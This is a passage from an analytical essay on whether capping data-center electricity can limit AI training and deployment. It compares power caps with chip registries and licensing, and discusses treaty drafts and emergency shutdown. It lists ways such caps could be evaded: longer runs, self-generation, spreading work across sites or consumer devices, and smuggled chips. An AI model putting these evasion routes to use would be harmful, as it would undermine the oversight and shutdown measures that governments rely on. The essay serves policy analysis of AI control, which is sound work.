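| Chips, and only algorithmic gains that work at any scale | 1.4 | 1.09 | 43 MW | 12 MW | 5.4 |
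| Chips only | 1.4 | 1 | 51 MW | 19 MW | 6.8 |
| Slower chips, and only gains that work at any scale | 1.28 | 1.09 | 51 MW | 19 MW | 6.9 |

The slower rows apply if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most algorithmic progress helps only large runs, because a developer trying to fit a run into a small site would miss most of the gain. But small models have in practice improved very quickly, so a government that counted on five years would be taking a big risk.

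The calculation also assumes that the run takes equally long at both sites. A developer who accepted a nine-month run instead of a three-month one would need 33 MW today rather than 100, and could fit the run under 10 MW after about 11 months of progress at the usual rates. A developer willing to let the run take two and a half years could start at 10 MW immediately.

Progress in algorithms isn't smooth either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed 7.2-fold. If an invention of that size arrived on the first day of the cap and worked in small runs too, the 5.4 years would shrink to nine months. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban large runs and also some research into better training methods. Nobody has measured how much such a research ban would slow progress. If it worked perfectly and chips kept improving, the "chips only" row would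 apply, and the cap would last almost seven years.

Other assumptions could make the cap last longer. Chips might improve more slowly than 28 percent a year, and developers cut off from large experiments might find fewer new methods. A small site might also be short of memory or fast connections, so a run there would use more energy than one with the same number of operations at a large site.

The problem gets worse over a longer period. Over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, algorithmic gains of only 1.09-fold a year would compound to 5.6-fold. Rubin's efficiency with 8-bit numbers could rise about 150-fold before reaching the estimated ceiling for ordinary chips. Together, these gains would let a watt do about 840 times as much as today, so the government would have to lower a 100 MW cap to about 120 kW to keep the same effect.

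### What happens at the frontier

A government might instead freeze the power of the largest sites at today's level, without trying to keep any particular capability out of reach. The most advanced AI would still improve, but more slowly. Computing at the record sites has grown 3.3-fold a year and algorithms have improved 2.7-fold a year, so effective computing has grown almost ninefold a year. With power frozen, only better chips and algorithms would contribute, and effective computing would grow 3.8-fold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective computing, as benchmark studies suggest, progress that now takes a year would take about 1.6 years.

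A freeze might also stop the algorithmic gains that come with larger budgets. If only Gundlach's 1.09-fold annual gain remained, effective computing would grow about 1.5-fold a year, and the same year of progress would take about 5.2 years. Both figures are for the start of the freeze and could change later, because chip efficiency will eventually approach its ceiling and developers who couldn't buy more power would have a strong reason to improve algorithms faster.

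The freeze would also have to cover all of a developer's sites together, because a cap on each building would mostly encourage companies to put up more buildings. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations, and that a network of sites across the United States could support up to 2 × 10^30 if the connections between them were fast enough.

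### Training, users and copies

Developers can make up for a shortage of power by training more slowly, because a model that took a year to train is as capable as one that took a month on the same data. They can then copy the trained model to any site with enough chips.

Running a model for users is harder to postpone. Users want answers within seconds, so the site needs enough power for its busiest hour. A company short of power could raise prices, send easy questions to a smaller model or run long jobs at night. A cap would make the service slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't stop the company from offering its most capable model to customers who paid enough.

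A cap limits the number of copies that can work at the same moment much more strictly, because waiting until night doesn't help. Suppose a large model needs 10^12 operations for each token, writes 50 tokens a second and uses the chips at a fifth of their peak. One megawatt at the Rubin site's efficiency could then run

7 × 10^18 × 0.2 / (50 × 10^12) = 28,000 copies

at about 36 watts each. The operator could also run a tenth as many copies at up to ten times the speed, as far as the hardware allowed. So the cap really limits how much the copies can write per second between them.

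At that rate, a 10 MW site that satellites might miss could run 280,000 copies. Aguirre's speed limit would allow about two million copies in one connected system, so it would hardly slow an AI workforce unless it was enormous.

The number of copies matters more for some dangers than others. One copy may be enough to help a criminal make a weapon, and no practical power cap would prevent that. The number matters for automated AI research because, in Tadepalli's model, one of the limits on research output is how many AI researchers the chips can support. A cap would keep that number down for a while. But he estimates that the work an AI does per unit of computing has grown 2.5-fold a year. With chips also improving 1.4-fold a year, a fixed amount of power would support ten times as much AI research in less than two years.

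Copies can also run at separate sites, because each needs only the few chips that hold the model. A cap on each site's power would therefore restrict training more than it restricted the number of copies. To limit the copies, a government would have to cap the total power used by a company or a whole country.

### The case for using power

Large amounts of power take a long time to arrange. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at one to two years for a data center, and two to three years for a very large one or a power plant. Buying chips takes about half a year. If a country left an agreement, other governments would have more warning of a new power plant than of a new order for chips.

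This works only if the cap is built into the equipment. An operator with a 100 MW connection who has promised to use only 10 MW can break that promise in an afternoon, whereas one whose transformers can deliver only 10 MW must install new ones before using 100 MW.

Utilities also meter nearly every large customer, and grid operators know how to disconnect them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once chips are in monitored buildings, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. They regard a complete shutdown as the last resort if other controls fail. The treaty draft also relies on shutdown. If inspectors can't be confident about what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

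A shutdown is also easy to check, because chips of any generation draw almost no power when they are off.

### The case against it

Large data centers also serve banks, shops and hospitals, so a cap on all of them would restrict those users along with AI developers. A cap only on AI sites would require checking which sites those were, and a company could easily describe a mixed building as an ordinary cloud service. The treaty draft calls for countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, in order to make inspection easier. Separating them would also make cutting power to AI sites much less harmful to other users.

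Developers can also generate their own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis. A limit on grid connections would push more developers to do this, so the rule would have to cover generators, batteries and fuel deliveries too. Cutting the grid supply in an emergency might have no effect for hours or days while backup generators ran.

The cap would also reward every gain in efficiency. A site limited to 100 MW in total could raise its IT power from 71 MW to 93 MW by replacing wasteful cooling with the best available, which is equivalent to almost ten months of progress in chips. Operators would buy the newest chips sooner and run them at lower speeds. If reversible chips became available, an owner could keep adding them under the same cap, although the computing would grow only as the square root of their number.

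A cap could still be useful, but a limit fixed in megawatts would restrict computing less each year as efficiency improved, and the cap itself would speed up that improvement. A government would need legal authority to keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would force some sites that had complied with the old limit to switch equipment off, and their owners would presumably object.

### Counting chips instead

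A limit in H100-equivalents doesn't weaken when chips become more efficient, because a chip that is twice as fast counts twice. Only better algorithms weaken it. With a tenfold margin, it lasts modestly longer than a cap on power if algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, 2.3 years instead of 1.7. If they improve only 1.09-fold a year, it lasts 27 years instead of 5.4. A limit on the number of chips, regardless of speed, would not have this advantage.

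Chips can also count operations, which a power meter can't. Aguirre proposes licensing chips for a fixed amount of computing, after which they stop until the authority renews the license. That would limit total computing as well as speed. The authority could also give each chip a list of others it may connect to, which would limit cluster size. Phones already have the kind of hardware security this needs, though Scher and colleagues think today's chips could not withstand a determined government.

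Aguirre's way of counting would cover distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The definitions in Keep the Future Human count all computing that went into a model's data, along with the computing behind any AI that produced that data, so the small model's total would include the large one's. An inspector would need good records to enforce this and could not do it by measuring power.

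Aguirre admits that his limits would become less effective over time too. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell 2.5-fold each year. He says a limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend.

Chip supply is easier to control than electricity supply because far fewer companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments could, in the worst case, halt chip production. Nobody could halt electricity production, because almost every country generates its own.

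Consumer devices might eventually make a power cap harder to enforce. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, a 2026 proposal under which the United States and China would register AI chips, inspect the buildings that house them and gain the ability to halt them remotely. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply of those devices. If algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year, the same model would need a tenth of that share after 2.3 years. Neither a chip registry nor a power cap would easily catch such a network, because its power use would be spread over millions of homes.

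Chip controls are weak against chips already sold. Perhaps a million have no known owner, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Monitoring power can help find hidden chips, because a cluster of 100,000 needs a large electricity supply. The treaty draft suggests visiting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data center. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but don't list it as useful for smaller ones. They rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents.

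A government could therefore regulate by power first, at the few hundred largest sites, while it built the registry of chips. Later it would rely mostly on the registry. Power readings would still help it check that declared chips were off, or that a building wasn't using more electricity than its listed chips could explain.

### What laws and treaty drafts use

No government appears to have limited AI by watts or by heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals, and the four that set numerical limits set them in operations, operations per second or H100s. ControlAI, a campaign group, likewise proposes that US developers should need a license to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model.

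The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses power and heat only as evidence and sets no limit in megawatts. It lists power and thermal measurements among the ways to check what declared chips are doing, and thermal images among the kinds of intelligence that countries may gather about each other. Its definition of AI hardware also covers power supplies and cooling equipment.

National rules follow the same pattern. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on data centers with fast internal networks and a peak of 10^20 operations a second, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. A site at that threshold would draw about 50 MW if it used H100s and 8-bit numbers, but the order didn't mention watts. The chip rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 also regulate hardware. Astral Codex Ten reports that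 they require chipmakers to check who their customers are and to have an outside laboratory confirm how fast the chips run.

Existing energy laws use watts for purposes other than limiting AI. In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy use, water use and waste heat every year. The rule is about efficiency and doesn't cover what the computers are computing. Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity, and Singapore decides how many megawatts of new data centers it will allow. Both policies could slow AI projects, but neither distinguishes AI from other computing.

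The closest precedent for a power threshold on one kind of computing is a special tariff in Québec for businesses that use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency mining. The province's utility, Hydro-Québec, can make these businesses cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. If a government copied the 50 kilowatt threshold for AI, a site of H100s just below it would need about 19 months to reach the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 operations. A site with the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin design would need less than three months.
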